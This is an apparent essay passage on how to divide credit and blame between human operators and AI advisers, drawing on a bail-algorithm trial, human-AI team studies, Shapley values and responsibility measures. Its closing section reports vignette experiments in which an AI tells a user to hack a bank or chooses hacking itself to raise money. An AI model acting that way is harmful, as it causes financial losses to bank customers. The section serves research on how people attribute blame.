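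Measured against chance, the agents' selection earns the AI a lot of credit. If ART were a single entry among 200,000, someone writing up 20 entries at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it, so the selection is worth about 13.3 bits. If 200 of the enzymes belonged to ART systems, a random 20 would include at least one about 2% of the time, which reduces the figure to 5.7 bits. Neither figure depends on what Mestre had in his drafts.

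Compared with what was about to be published anyway, the credit could be small. Count the years out of the next 20 in which the finding is public. Suppose that without Anthropic's search, Mestre's team would have published it after one year with probability p, and that otherwise nobody would have published it within the 20 years. Then

credit of the search = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 20 years.

| Chance that the team would have published after a year | Credit of Anthropic's search |
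|---|---|
| 0% | 20 years |
| 50% | 10.5 years |
| 90% | 2.9 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

Even with a 90% chance that the finding would have been published anyway, about two-thirds of the credit comes from the 10% chance that it would not. It is unclear how close Mestre's work was to publication. The dissertation drafts suggest that it might have appeared soon, but if he described the system in 2022, it had gone unpublished for four years. Other laboratories might have found ART in the meantime, which would lower the credit further, while any laboratory results that Mestre's team lacked would raise it.

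This default can't establish who was first. Now that Anthropic has published, Mestre's own publication would add little to public knowledge, so he gets little credit against the new status quo, even if he found the system years earlier. Scientists usually give credit for priority, which depends on dates and evidence of independent work. Dated drafts could support Mestre's claim to priority, and the agents' prompts and logs would help show how independent the search was.

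The human share of credit for Anthropic's own work depends just as much on the default. If each step is scored separately, the initial prompt gets no credit, because nothing would have been found if nobody had answered it, and the agents get all the credit up to the laboratory tests. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin. Recul quotes him as saying that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and he noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Testing his view would require giving the same agents to people without that expertise and seeing whether they still found ART.

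Other critics compare the agents with existing practice in biology. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary, MIT Technology Review cited the biologist Lucas Harrington's argument that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The magazine still counted narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring as legitimate scientific work. If biologists could have done this narrowing with their usual tools, the agents' credit is the time and labour they saved, which could be considerable even if Harrington is right that the discovery has yet to be made.

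## One bail trial scored against all four baselines

Too little is public about the ART search to say how much of it the AI steered. Ben-Michael and colleagues give far more detail about their bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, including counts of how often the judge followed or rejected each kind of recommendation. We can use these counts to judge who steered the decisions, but the answer depends on the baseline.

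### The judge and the formula

At a first hearing in Dane County, a judge decides on what terms an arrestee can go free before trial. A signature bond lets the arrestee leave without paying, while cash bail requires a deposit first. The judge's decision doesn't fully determine who stays in jail, because some people pay the bail and some with a signature bond are still held at the request of another authority.

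The adviser is the Public Safety Assessment, a much simpler system than a modern language model. It uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrestee will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores and some local information into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases, but the researchers have the recommendation for every case.

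In 943 cases the judge did not see the recommendation:

| Judge's decision | Algorithm recommended a signature bond | Algorithm recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In 948 cases the judge did see it:

| Judge's decision | Algorithm recommended a signature bond | Algorithm recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 543 | 162 |
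| Cash bail | 70 | 173 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues report that showing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. They did not score the trial against all four baselines, so the other steering figures here are new calculations from their counts.

### Who steered the decisions

Each baseline suggests an obvious verdict.

| Baseline | What the counts show | Obvious verdict |
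|---|---|---|
| The judge without the recommendation | Agreement rises only from 69.9% to 75.5%, and cash bail from 25.2% to 25.6% | The judge steered |
| Every recommendation carried out | 75.5% of decisions would have been the same | The algorithm steered |
| A signature bond for everyone | 173 of the 243 cash-bail decisions match a recommendation | The algorithm steered |
| A coin flip | The judge matches 75.5% of recommendations instead of 50% | The algorithm had a good deal of influence |

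The rate of cash bail barely moved, which makes the judge's case look strongest in the first row, but it stayed steady because two changes nearly cancelled out. Where the algorithm recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43.3% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 51.6% after seeing it. Where the algorithm recommended a signature bond, cash bail fell from 14.9% to 11.4%, although a drop that small could be chance. Together, these shifts amount to about 5% of all decisions.

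Even 5% is a minimum, because changes can also cancel out within each kind of case if the judge sometimes reacted against the recommendation. The recommendation could have changed as many as 51% of decisions and still produced the same counts. For that to happen, the judge, on seeing a recommendation of cash bail, would have had to release everyone who would otherwise have had to pay, and require cash bail from nearly everyone else. That would be very strange behavior, so the true figure is probably much closer to 5%, but the trial alone can't rule out a higher one.

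The judge's own steering is easier to count. There were 232 overrides, or 24.5% of the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

The judge therefore changed nearly five times as many decisions as the algorithm did, if the algorithm changed only the minimum of 5%. The judge gave a signature bond in 162 cases where the algorithm recommended cash bail, and set cash bail in 70 cases where it recommended a signature bond. If the court had followed every recommendation, 35.3% of arrestees would have had cash bail instead of 25.6%.

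Three-quarters of the decisions would have been the same without the judge, but this is weak evidence about how much the algorithm influenced them. The judge's decisions matched 69.9% of the recommendations even when the judge hadn't seen them. In most cases the two would have reached the same decision separately, so removing either one would not have changed the outcome.

The third row has a similar problem. The judge imposed cash bail in 173 of the 335 cases where the algorithm recommended it. At the rate seen without the recommendation, the judge would have imposed it in about 145 of them anyway, so showing the recommendation accounts for a net increase of only about 28. The judge overrode the other 162 recommendations, almost half.

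Scoring in steps from the default gives the algorithm more credit. If the default is a signature bond for everyone, the algorithm's recommendations depart from it in 335 cases and the judge then changes 232 recommendations, so the algorithm's step is larger. But a recommendation has no effect until the judge acts on it, so one could equally attribute all 243 departures from the default to the judge. If the default is instead the court's practice without the algorithm, the comparison is the same as with the judge alone, and the algorithm's share drops back to about 5%.

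A coin flip is too easy a comparison because the judge and the algorithm both favoured signature bonds, and two parties with the same preference often agree by accident. Someone who imposed cash bail on a random 25.6% of arrestees would match the recommendation about 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

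κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was (0.755 − 0.571) ÷ (1 − 0.571) = 0.43 when the judge saw the recommendation and 0.30 when the judge did not. Much of the agreement beyond chance therefore does not come from the advice. It probably arises because judges and risk formulas both use criminal records.

MEG, the measure of goal-directedness described earlier, is open to the same mistake. When the goal being tested is to follow the recommendation, the judge's decisions score 0.20 bits out of a possible 1 if the recommendation is visible. They still score 0.12 bits if it is hidden, even though the judge can't be trying to follow a recommendation they haven't seen.

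No group in the trial received random advice, so a judge who moved slightly towards any official-looking recommendation could have produced the same counts as one who recognised which recommendations were well founded. One way to look for a difference is to check whether the judge made fewer errors with the advice.

### Whether the decisions got better

The errors are again wrongful release and unnecessary cash bail. Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives estimates with misbehavior defined as committing a new crime. The table shows them as differences per hundred cases, with both errors counted equally. A positive number means more errors.

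| Comparison | Signature bond, then a new crime | Unnecessary cash bail | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with algorithm, compared with judge alone | +1.8 | +2.4 | +4.2 |
| Algorithm alone, compared with judge alone | −4.0 to +2.0 | +6.7 to +12.7 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| Algorithm alone, compared with judge with algorithm | −5.8 to +0.2 | +4.2 to +10.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

The estimate of 4.2 more errors has a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 fewer to 11.2 more, so the trial did not detect an effect of the advice on the judge's accuracy. The ranges in the other two rows reflect only the unseen outcomes described earlier, and sampling error would widen them.

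The algorithm's credit over the judge alone is about −4 by this estimate, but it could be from −11 to +3. The judge's credit over the unchecked algorithm is between −2 and +10 before allowing for sampling error. The judge probably helped more than the algorithm did, though these figures don't prove it.

One might expect the advice to have had no effect on errors, since the rate of cash bail hardly changed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, rewrites the comparison in a way that shows why this doesn't follow:

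change in cost = (1 + ℓ) × change in bad releases − ℓ × change in all releases.

Here a release means a signature bond, a bad release is one followed by a new crime, and ℓ is again the relative loss from unnecessary cash bail. With ℓ = 1, a simple comparison of the two groups gives an estimated increase of 2 × 1.9 + 0.4 = 4.2. The release rate fell by only 0.4 points, so nearly all of the increase comes from which people the judge released. The increase may be only noise.

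The relative harm of the two errors matters more when comparing the judge with the unchecked algorithm, because the algorithm is harsher. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 for ℓ, the harm of unnecessary cash bail relative to that of a wrongful release. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favours the judge alone once ℓ is at least 1.63. For new violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35. Below these thresholds the evidence is ambiguous, and it doesn't clearly favour the algorithm at any value tested. People may reasonably disagree about ℓ, especially since unnecessary bail harms the arrestee, while a new crime may harm somebody else.

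Giving everyone a signature bond is a hard baseline to beat. If both errors count equally, cash bail reduces total errors only if more than half of the people who receive it would otherwise have committed a new crime. About 25% of all arrestees in the trial committed one. To beat the baseline, the judge and the algorithm would have had to give cash bail to people with roughly twice the average risk, and nobody can check directly whether they did.

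A coin flip is right half the time on average, however people behave. In the worst case, where every cash-bail decision was unnecessary and everyone who committed a new crime was out on a signature bond, the judge with the algorithm would have made about 51 errors per hundred cases. The real number is almost certainly lower, but beating a coin flip is a low standard for a court.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the algorithm's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. The model chose unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge and made more errors overall. This is weak evidence about what a language model could do, because the researchers told it to weigh unnecessary incarceration against the three risks without specifying how much each should count, and because the experiment dates from 2024.

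They then looked for types of case in which the court should show the judge the recommendation. The best rule they found for new crimes would show it only for arrestees with fairly high risk scores and a warning of possible violence. Compared with never showing it, this would reduce errors by only about 1 per hundred cases. An adviser can therefore deserve credit in a few cases even if its average credit is zero or negative.

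All of these results come from interim data. Shin warns that the data cover half of the trial's observations and half of the follow-up period, and that the researchers use them to illustrate the method, not to draw conclusions about bail. In the version published in September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues still find that the recommendations do not significantly improve the judge's decisions and that the algorithm alone does worse than the judge.

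In *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial in which a simple risk tool and a programme of phone reminders raised the share of defendants released without bail from 14% to 60%. Missed court dates did not change significantly. Compared with judges alone, this combination changed decisions far more than the algorithm in Dane County did. The credit belongs to the tool and the reminders together, since the reminders may be what kept people coming to court.

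### The same reversal across 106 experiments

A single trial with an old-fashioned formula can't show how often the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

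The experiments measured success in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever party did better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

A manager deciding whether to give her staff an AI would naturally look at the 0.64. If she could also let the AI work alone, the second result would matter more, because her best alternative might be to use only the staff or only the AI. However, this baseline is slightly biased against the combinations. When the two parties are about equally good, luck helps determine which scores higher in an experiment, so taking the higher score overstates how good the better party is.

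The average also combines two groups of experiments with very different results. When humans were better than the AI, the combination beat the humans by 0.46, so the humans and the AI both earned positive credit. When the AI was better, the combination beat the humans by 0.74 but fell short of the AI by 0.54, so the AI's credit was strongly positive and the humans' was clearly negative.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of correct answers, and the credits are differences between those percentages.

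| Task | Humans alone | AI alone | Together | AI's credit | Humans' credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +17 |

The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, but it earned more credit on the hotel reviews, where the combined result was much worse. The people needed more help with the reviews because they were right only slightly more than half the time. Their own credit was lower on the reviews (−4) than on the birds (+17).

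Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Humans made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so this skill would have mattered a lot. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

The kind of task mattered too. The combination fell short of the better party by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options. It beat the better party by 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so this gain could be chance. Only about a tenth of the results came from such open-ended tasks, even though they are now a common use of AI. The review also leaves out tasks that neither party can do alone, where the combination could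 help most.

The experiments are old by AI standards. As models improve, the AI should be stronger on more tasks, and if the pattern holds, more human checks will earn negative credit. But the results vary enormously between experiments, and the average is a poor guide to any particular case. In Dane County, for example, the judge appears to have been better than the algorithm. When the human was better in the experiments, the combination usually beat both, but the trial found no sign of such a gain.

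A more recent study also departs from the pattern of positive credit for the AI and negative credit for humans. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that assessed whether quantitative social science research was reproducible. The AI earned no detectable credit over the human-only teams, but AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led ones. An AI-led team is only a rough stand-in for an unchecked AI, but greater human control seems to have helped on this task.

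## Why the verdicts differ and what credit-sharing formulas can settle

The human-alone and unchecked-AI baselines often favour different parties because each measures what one party adds when the other is already there. The AI's credit is v(HA) − v(H) and the operator's is v(HA) − v(A). Together they come to

2v(HA) − v(H) − v(A) = [v(HA) − v0] + I,

where v(HA) − v0 is the pair's whole gain and I is the interaction:

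I = v(HA) − v(H) − v(A) + v0.

So the two parties' separate credits add up to the whole gain only if the interaction is zero. They add up to less than the gain if the interaction is negative, and more if it is positive.

For the hundred patients, the AI's credit is 30 and the operator's is 10. What each of them does stays exactly the same whichever baseline is used, but the interaction between them changes. It is zero if the routine treatment cures 50 patients, −40 against random treatment, which cures 10, and +20 if the routine treatment cures 70. Against random treatment, the two seem to duplicate each other's work, because the AI adds 70 recoveries to random treatment but only 30 to the operator's. Against the better routine treatment, they seem to reinforce each other, because the AI adds only 10 recoveries to that treatment but 30 to the operator's.

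### When either would do and when both are needed

Suppose a patient will die without the right drug, and the operator and the AI would each have chosen it alone. If a cure is worth 100, then v(H), v(A) and v(HA) are all 100, and v0 is 0. Removing either party leaves the value at 100, so both get zero credit for the cure.

Now suppose only the AI recognises the patient's rare disease, and only the operator knows about an allergy that makes the usual drug for it fatal. The patient would die if either worked alone, so each gets the full 100.

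*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives a three-party example from charitable giving. Victoria hears about effective giving through one organisation, finds charities through another, and donates $1 million. The donation would not have happened without all three, so each gets credit for $1 million, and the total credit is $3 million.

Each of these credits correctly measures what would be lost without that party, but it is a mistake to add them up or to act on several at once. In the redundant case, a hospital could drop either the operator or the AI and lose nothing, but if it dropped both because each had zero credit, the patient would die.

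### Whether interacting causes have shares

Some philosophers and scientists doubt that a joint result can be divided at all. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic argument in 1974, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). If two men lay bricks, he writes, we can fairly count the bricks each one laid. But if one man only prepares the mortar for the other, it makes no sense to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. An operator and an AI that treat separate patients are like the two bricklayers. When they decide together how to treat the same patient, they are more like the man who prepares the mortar and the man who lays the bricks.

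Lewontin criticized the analysis of variance, a statistical technique that divides the variation in a population among its causes. He objected that it does not measure how much each cause contributed to a result. For example, if every hospital used the same AI and their doctors differed widely in skill, the AI would account for none of the variation in recoveries, even if it saved 30 of every 100 patients at each hospital. Lewontin thought scientists should study the full table of results for each combination of causes. For an operator and an adviser, that table consists of v0, v(H), v(A) and v(HA).

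Dividing a result does make sense in some parts of physics. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay from 1988, Sober (2010) considers a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law the electrical one, so we can work out from the particle's own circumstances which contributes more. No similar law gives the part of a recovery that comes from a recommendation by itself, since a recommendation can't cure a patient unless someone carries it out.

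The best reply starts from Holland's point that effects are always relative to an alternative. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, applies this to single cases by subtracting the outcome under the alternative from the actual outcome, with everything else held fixed. In his invented example, a genetically modified plant with expensive fertiliser grows to 85 units. With average fertiliser it would have reached 55, so the fertiliser has a strength of 30. A normal breed with the expensive fertiliser would have reached 80, so the breed has a strength of 5. Northcott thinks people deny that such comparisons are possible because they tacitly imagine a plant with no genes or no environment at all. Neither plant would grow, so measured against those alternatives each cause has a strength of 85.

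Which cause matters more also depends on the alternatives. If a farmer can afford either a fertiliser upgrade that adds 7.5 units to average height or a change of breeds that adds 2.5, she should buy the fertiliser. If the available fertiliser upgrade would add 3 units and the available breeds 5, she should change the breeds.

Northcott is right that these differences make sense for a single plant, as they do for a single patient. But his example is easy because it has no interaction between breed and fertiliser. A normal breed with average fertiliser would reach 50, and the 30 and the 5 add up exactly to the plant's advantage over that. In the rare-disease case, the same subtraction gives each party 100 out of a total gain of 100. Lewontin's objection therefore still applies to percentages, but not to the differences.

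Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, go further and argue that causation doesn't come in degrees. They imagine that one of them had the idea for their paper, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. If someone asks which of them contributed more, they would ask what is being measured. Each measure is useful for some purpose, such as deciding who owes whom gratitude or who should do the revisions, but they see no reason to call any one measure the true degree of causation. The same approach seems sensible for an operator and an AI. Little is lost by reporting that the AI added 30 recoveries to the operator's own 60 without calling this the AI's share of the causation.

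### The two-party Shapley value

Sometimes people still need shares that add up to the whole, for example to divide a bonus. The Shapley value, from game theory, provides them. We start with neither party, add them one at a time, and record how much each contributes. Then we average over the two possible orders.

| Order | The AI adds | The operator adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then operator | v(A) − v0 | v(HA) − v(A) |
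| Operator, then AI | v(HA) − v(H) | v(H) − v0 |

The averages are

AI's share = ½[v(HA) − v(H) + v(A) − v0]

operator's share = ½[v(HA) − v(A) + v(H) − v0].

The two parties' shares always add up to the whole gain, v(HA) − v0. Each share is that party's separate credit minus half of the interaction. The top row of the table is the earlier step-by-step scoring with the status-quo default, so that method is the Shapley calculation with one of the two orders left out.

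Subtracting the operator's share from the AI's leaves

v(A) − v(H).

Since v0 cancels in the difference between the two parties' credits, it cannot change which party ranks first. For the hundred patients, the AI leads by 80 − 60 = 20 whatever would have happened without either party, though v0 does change the proportions in which they share the credit.

| Replacement for both parties | v0 | AI's share | Operator's share | AI's percentage |
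|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 10 | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Routine treatment | 50 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| A better routine treatment | 70 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

If the routine treatment cured 80, the AI would get 15 and the operator −5, so the AI's share would be 150% of the total. A stronger default therefore raises the vendor's percentage even though it lowers the vendor's credit.

The joint outcome's value, v(HA), cancels as well. The Shapley ranking therefore depends only on who would do better without the other, and one could work it out without observing the two together. An operator ranks below the AI whether their check raises recoveries from 80 to 90 or lowers them from 80 to 70.

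In both extreme cases, the Shapley value gives each party 50. That may be a fair way to split a bonus, but it hides the difference between a hospital that could manage with either party alone and one that needs both.

### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

People trust the Shapley value largely because a theorem shows that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole gain, a party that never makes a difference gets nothing, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, and each party's share for two combined tasks is the sum of its shares for the separate tasks.

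The condition about equal parties matters a lot. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example with three factors that are all indispensable. Always adding them in the same order gives the last one all the credit, yet still meets several of the usual conditions. The Shapley value gives each factor a third. One could argue for a fixed order with an AI adviser, because its recommendation always comes before the operator's decision, but the operator would then get all the credit for the patient with the rare disease.

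The theorem also takes v(H), v(A) and v0 as given, but the ranking can flip depending on what replaces the missing party when v(H) or v(A) is calculated. Suppose the unchecked AI cures 55 patients, and the operator cures 60 with no advice but only 45 with random advice. Together they cure 80, and v0 is 10.

| What replaces the AI's advice | v(H) | AI's share | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
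| No advice | 60 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| Random advice | 45 | 40 | 30 |

The operator leads by 5 if we compare her results with what she achieves without advice, but the AI leads by 10 if we compare them with what she achieves with random advice. Who leads can also depend on what replaces the operator. In the running example, the AI leads because always accepting its advice cures 80 patients. If a coin flip instead decides between its advice and a random treatment, only 45 recover and the operator leads by 15.

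Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem among methods that use the Shapley value to divide a model's prediction among its inputs. Some use the fixed values or random draws described earlier, while others average the predictions for all cases in the data that share the remaining inputs. These choices give such different results that Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a reason to prefer any one method.

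Some of the results are also odd. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements, and it ended up using only three. The averaging method still gave the other seven some of the credit, because learning one of a patient's measurements narrows down which patient it is, and so reveals something about the measurements the model does use.

In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions often matched the algorithm's recommendation even when the judge hadn't seen it. Anyone who used court records to estimate the algorithm's contribution from how well its recommendations predicted the decisions would give it credit in those cases too.

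Sundararajan and Najmi favour replacing missing inputs with fixed baseline values, and they prove that this version is the only one that meets a longer list of conditions. Someone still has to choose the baseline, and they suggest fitting it to the purpose of the explanation. For instance, someone refused a loan could be compared with an imaginary applicant of the same age, so the explanation covers only things she can change. They admit that in some situations no baseline is clearly better than the others.

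Such shares also seem unlikely to help people decide. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they represent a missing input. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some with no explanation of the AI's risk score. No version made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. The study didn't test shares for humans and AI systems, but an exact-looking share such as 62.5% might well also increase confidence without improving accuracy.

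### Degrees of responsibility

Another way to handle the redundant case is to ask how far each party was from making the difference. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 ÷ (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of her voters was decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

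For the patient whom either party would have saved, the AI's advice would have been decisive if the operator had been unable to find the right drug. That is one change, so the AI and the operator each have a responsibility of ½.

| Case | Separate credit | Shapley share of the gain | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either party would have succeeded alone | 0 each | ½ each | ½ each |
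| Both parties are indispensable | The whole gain each | ½ each | 1 each |

Degrees of responsibility distinguish the two cases and still give everyone some responsibility, but they don't add up to a fixed total. The six voters in the close election have a combined responsibility of 6, and the eleven in the landslide have less than 2.

The two methods agree if no patient needs both parties to recover. Suppose none of the hundred patients would recover without treatment (v0 = 0), and the pair cures exactly those whom at least one party would have cured alone. Then 30 patients need the AI to recover, 10 need the operator, and 50 would recover with either alone. The AI's degrees of responsibility add up to 30 + 25 = 55 and the operator's to 10 + 25 = 35, which are also their Shapley shares.

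The details of the model can change the verdict. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. In a model that records only who threw, each child has a responsibility of ½. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's responsibility drops to 0. Suzy's is then 1 or ½, depending on whether we allow the possibility that Billy's accurate throw would have missed.

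Similarly, an operator may have settled on the right drug before she opens the AI's recommendation. A model that records only their two opinions gives each of them half the credit, but one that also records the order of events could treat the advice like Billy's rock.

Responsibility also depends on which changes count as possible. A later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), describes an election in which one person controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both back the winner. The person with 3 votes gets a responsibility of ½, because those votes would have been decisive if the other person had split the 8 votes evenly. If each person had to cast all their votes the same way, the 3 votes could never have been decisive, and the responsibility would be 0.

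Chockler and Halpern separate blame from responsibility because blame depends on what people knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

### Following an effect through later decisions

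An operator and an adviser often make a series of decisions, and changing one decision alters what both do next. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, developed a way to trace the effect of a single action through such a series.

Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At step 10, the clinician follows the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually fails. They estimate an 82% chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had instead given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Part of this effect comes directly from the change in the patient's condition, and part comes from the different decisions the clinician and the AI would have made afterwards.

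To separate the effect of the later treatments from that of the patient's condition, Triantafyllou and colleagues keep the original treatment at step 10 but give the patient the later treatments that would have followed the vasopressors. This alone raises the chance of success by about 37 percentage points, or 45.6% of the total effect. They attribute the other 54.4% to the patient's condition. They then use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the AI and the clinician, giving the AI the larger share.

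This can make a verdict about blame more precise. A clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI may foresee how ventilation will affect the patient but not how the AI will respond. In that case, Triantafyllou and colleagues would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision. The remaining 26.5% is the part of the effect that occurs through the AI's later recommendations.

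They tested the method on 600 simulated treatments that had failed, selecting 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The effect of letting only the clinician respond to the change and the effect of letting only the AI respond did not add up to the effect of letting both respond, with a discrepancy as large as 95%. The Shapley shares add up to that joint effect by definition.

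The researchers also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. As trust rose, the clinician's share of the effect that ran through later decisions fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this intuitive because such a clinician has no influence on the later treatments. But trusting the AI completely is a choice, and a hospital may reasonably hold the clinician responsible for it.

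The method still needs a baseline, since the effect of ventilation depends on which treatment replaces it. It also relies on an assumption about how chance events would have turned out after a different action. Researchers can build this assumption into a simulator, but they can't confirm it from a real patient's records.

### When people are rewarded for their credit

Credit affects behaviour once people are paid or promoted for it, and rewarding each party for its own credit can lower the joint result. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press one button once. Each press of the green button spares two chickens a life on a factory farm. The red button spares three chickens in total, but only if both press it.

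| | Bob presses red | Bob presses green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses red | 3 | 2 |
| Alice presses green | 2 | 4 |

Alice goes first and is convinced that Bob will press red. She expects a credit of 3 for pressing red, since his press would achieve nothing without hers, and only 2 for pressing green. So she presses red. Bob faces the same choice and also presses red. They receive a total credit of 6 for sparing three chickens, when they could have spared four.

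Alice's mistake was to treat Bob's choice as fixed. Suppose he would have copied her, but would have pressed green if she had not been there. Then he would have spared two chickens without her, so her credit is 3 − 2 = 1 for pressing red and 4 − 2 = 2 for pressing green. If she had used these numbers, she would have pressed green.

Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that the Shapley value handles cases with several parties better than separate credit does. It works well in this case because it leads both Alice and Bob to press green. They each get 1.5 in credit if both press red, but each gets 2 for pressing green whatever the other does.

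But the Shapley value can also lead people to make worse choices. If Bob has already pressed red and can't take it back, Alice can bring the total to 3 by pressing red or to 2 by pressing green. Her Shapley share is still 1.5 for red and 2 for green, so to maximize her share she would press green and spare one fewer chicken. We can avoid this by treating Bob's press as part of the situation and calculating shares only for decisions that are still open. Only Alice's decision is then open, so her share equals her separate credit.

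Under either rule, a party can improve its score by making the other look worse. If a hospital pays a vendor according to v(HA) − v(H), the vendor gains as much when doctors cure five fewer patients without the AI as when they cure five more with it. Under the Shapley rule, the vendor's share rises by 2.5 in both cases. The hospital can remove this incentive by measuring v(H) before the AI arrives and using that figure for the length of the contract.

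## How people judge who caused a joint outcome

Few people who divide credit or blame use a formula. Jurors, managers and colleagues hear what happened and form an opinion. Psychologists can ask them for that opinion and for what they think would have happened otherwise. If people judge by counterfactual comparison, the two answers should roughly match.

### When the AI instructs and the person acts

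*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US, who all read a story about a hacked bank. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution, so a low rating on this question means the party made a big difference.

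In the version that most resembles an adviser working with an operator, an AI tells Henry Brown to "generate money quickly by infiltrating accounts at Zonda National Bank". Brown finds the security flaws and transfers the money himself. The roughly 80 people who read this version rated Brown 83 as a cause and the AI 57, but they thought the losses were about as unlikely to happen without the AI as without Brown.

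The human-alone and unchecked-AI baselines would probably both give the opposite verdict. Under the unchecked-AI baseline, Brown's contribution is zero, because he did exactly what the AI recommended and carrying out the recommendation without him would have led to the same losses. Under the human-alone baseline, the entire loss is attributed to the AI if Brown would never have thought of robbing a bank. The question didn't specify what would replace Brown, and participants presumably imagined that nobody would carry out the recommendation.

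In another experiment, about 55 people read the story with the roles reversed.

| Version | Party | Rating as a cause | Likelihood of the losses without that party |
|---|---|---|---|
| User instructs, AI hacks | User | 82 | 24 |
| User instructs, AI hacks | AI | 62 | 22 |
| AI instructs, Brown hacks | AI | 57 | 31 |
| AI instructs, Brown hacks | Brown | 83 | 29 |

People rate the human 82 or 83 in either role. The counterfactual ratings do not differ detectably between the two versions, so they can't explain why people rate the same act about 20 points higher when a human does it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI has little freedom to refuse an instruction, but that a human who obeys one has chosen to.

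Ratings also depend heavily on who chooses the means. When the AI says only "generate money quickly" and Brown decides to hack the bank, his rating rises to 92 and the AI's falls to 25. When the user gives that vague instruction and the AI decides on hacking, the AI gets 80 and the user 51. In both versions, participants also thought the losses less likely without the party who chose the means, so the causal and counterfactual judgements agree here. Letting the AI choose the goal as well makes almost no further difference. The user still gets 48, although he only told the AI that he wanted money for a political campaign.

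Carro and Lagnado then added the company that developed the AI, though only to stories in which the AI does the hacking. In one story, the user orders the hack, and the developer has released the AI knowing that it could help attack banks. Participants rated the user highest as a cause (86), above the developer (78) and the AI (54), even though they thought the user's absence would have done the least to prevent the losses. They judged the losses fairly likely without the user (59), but much less likely without the developer (29) or the AI (24).

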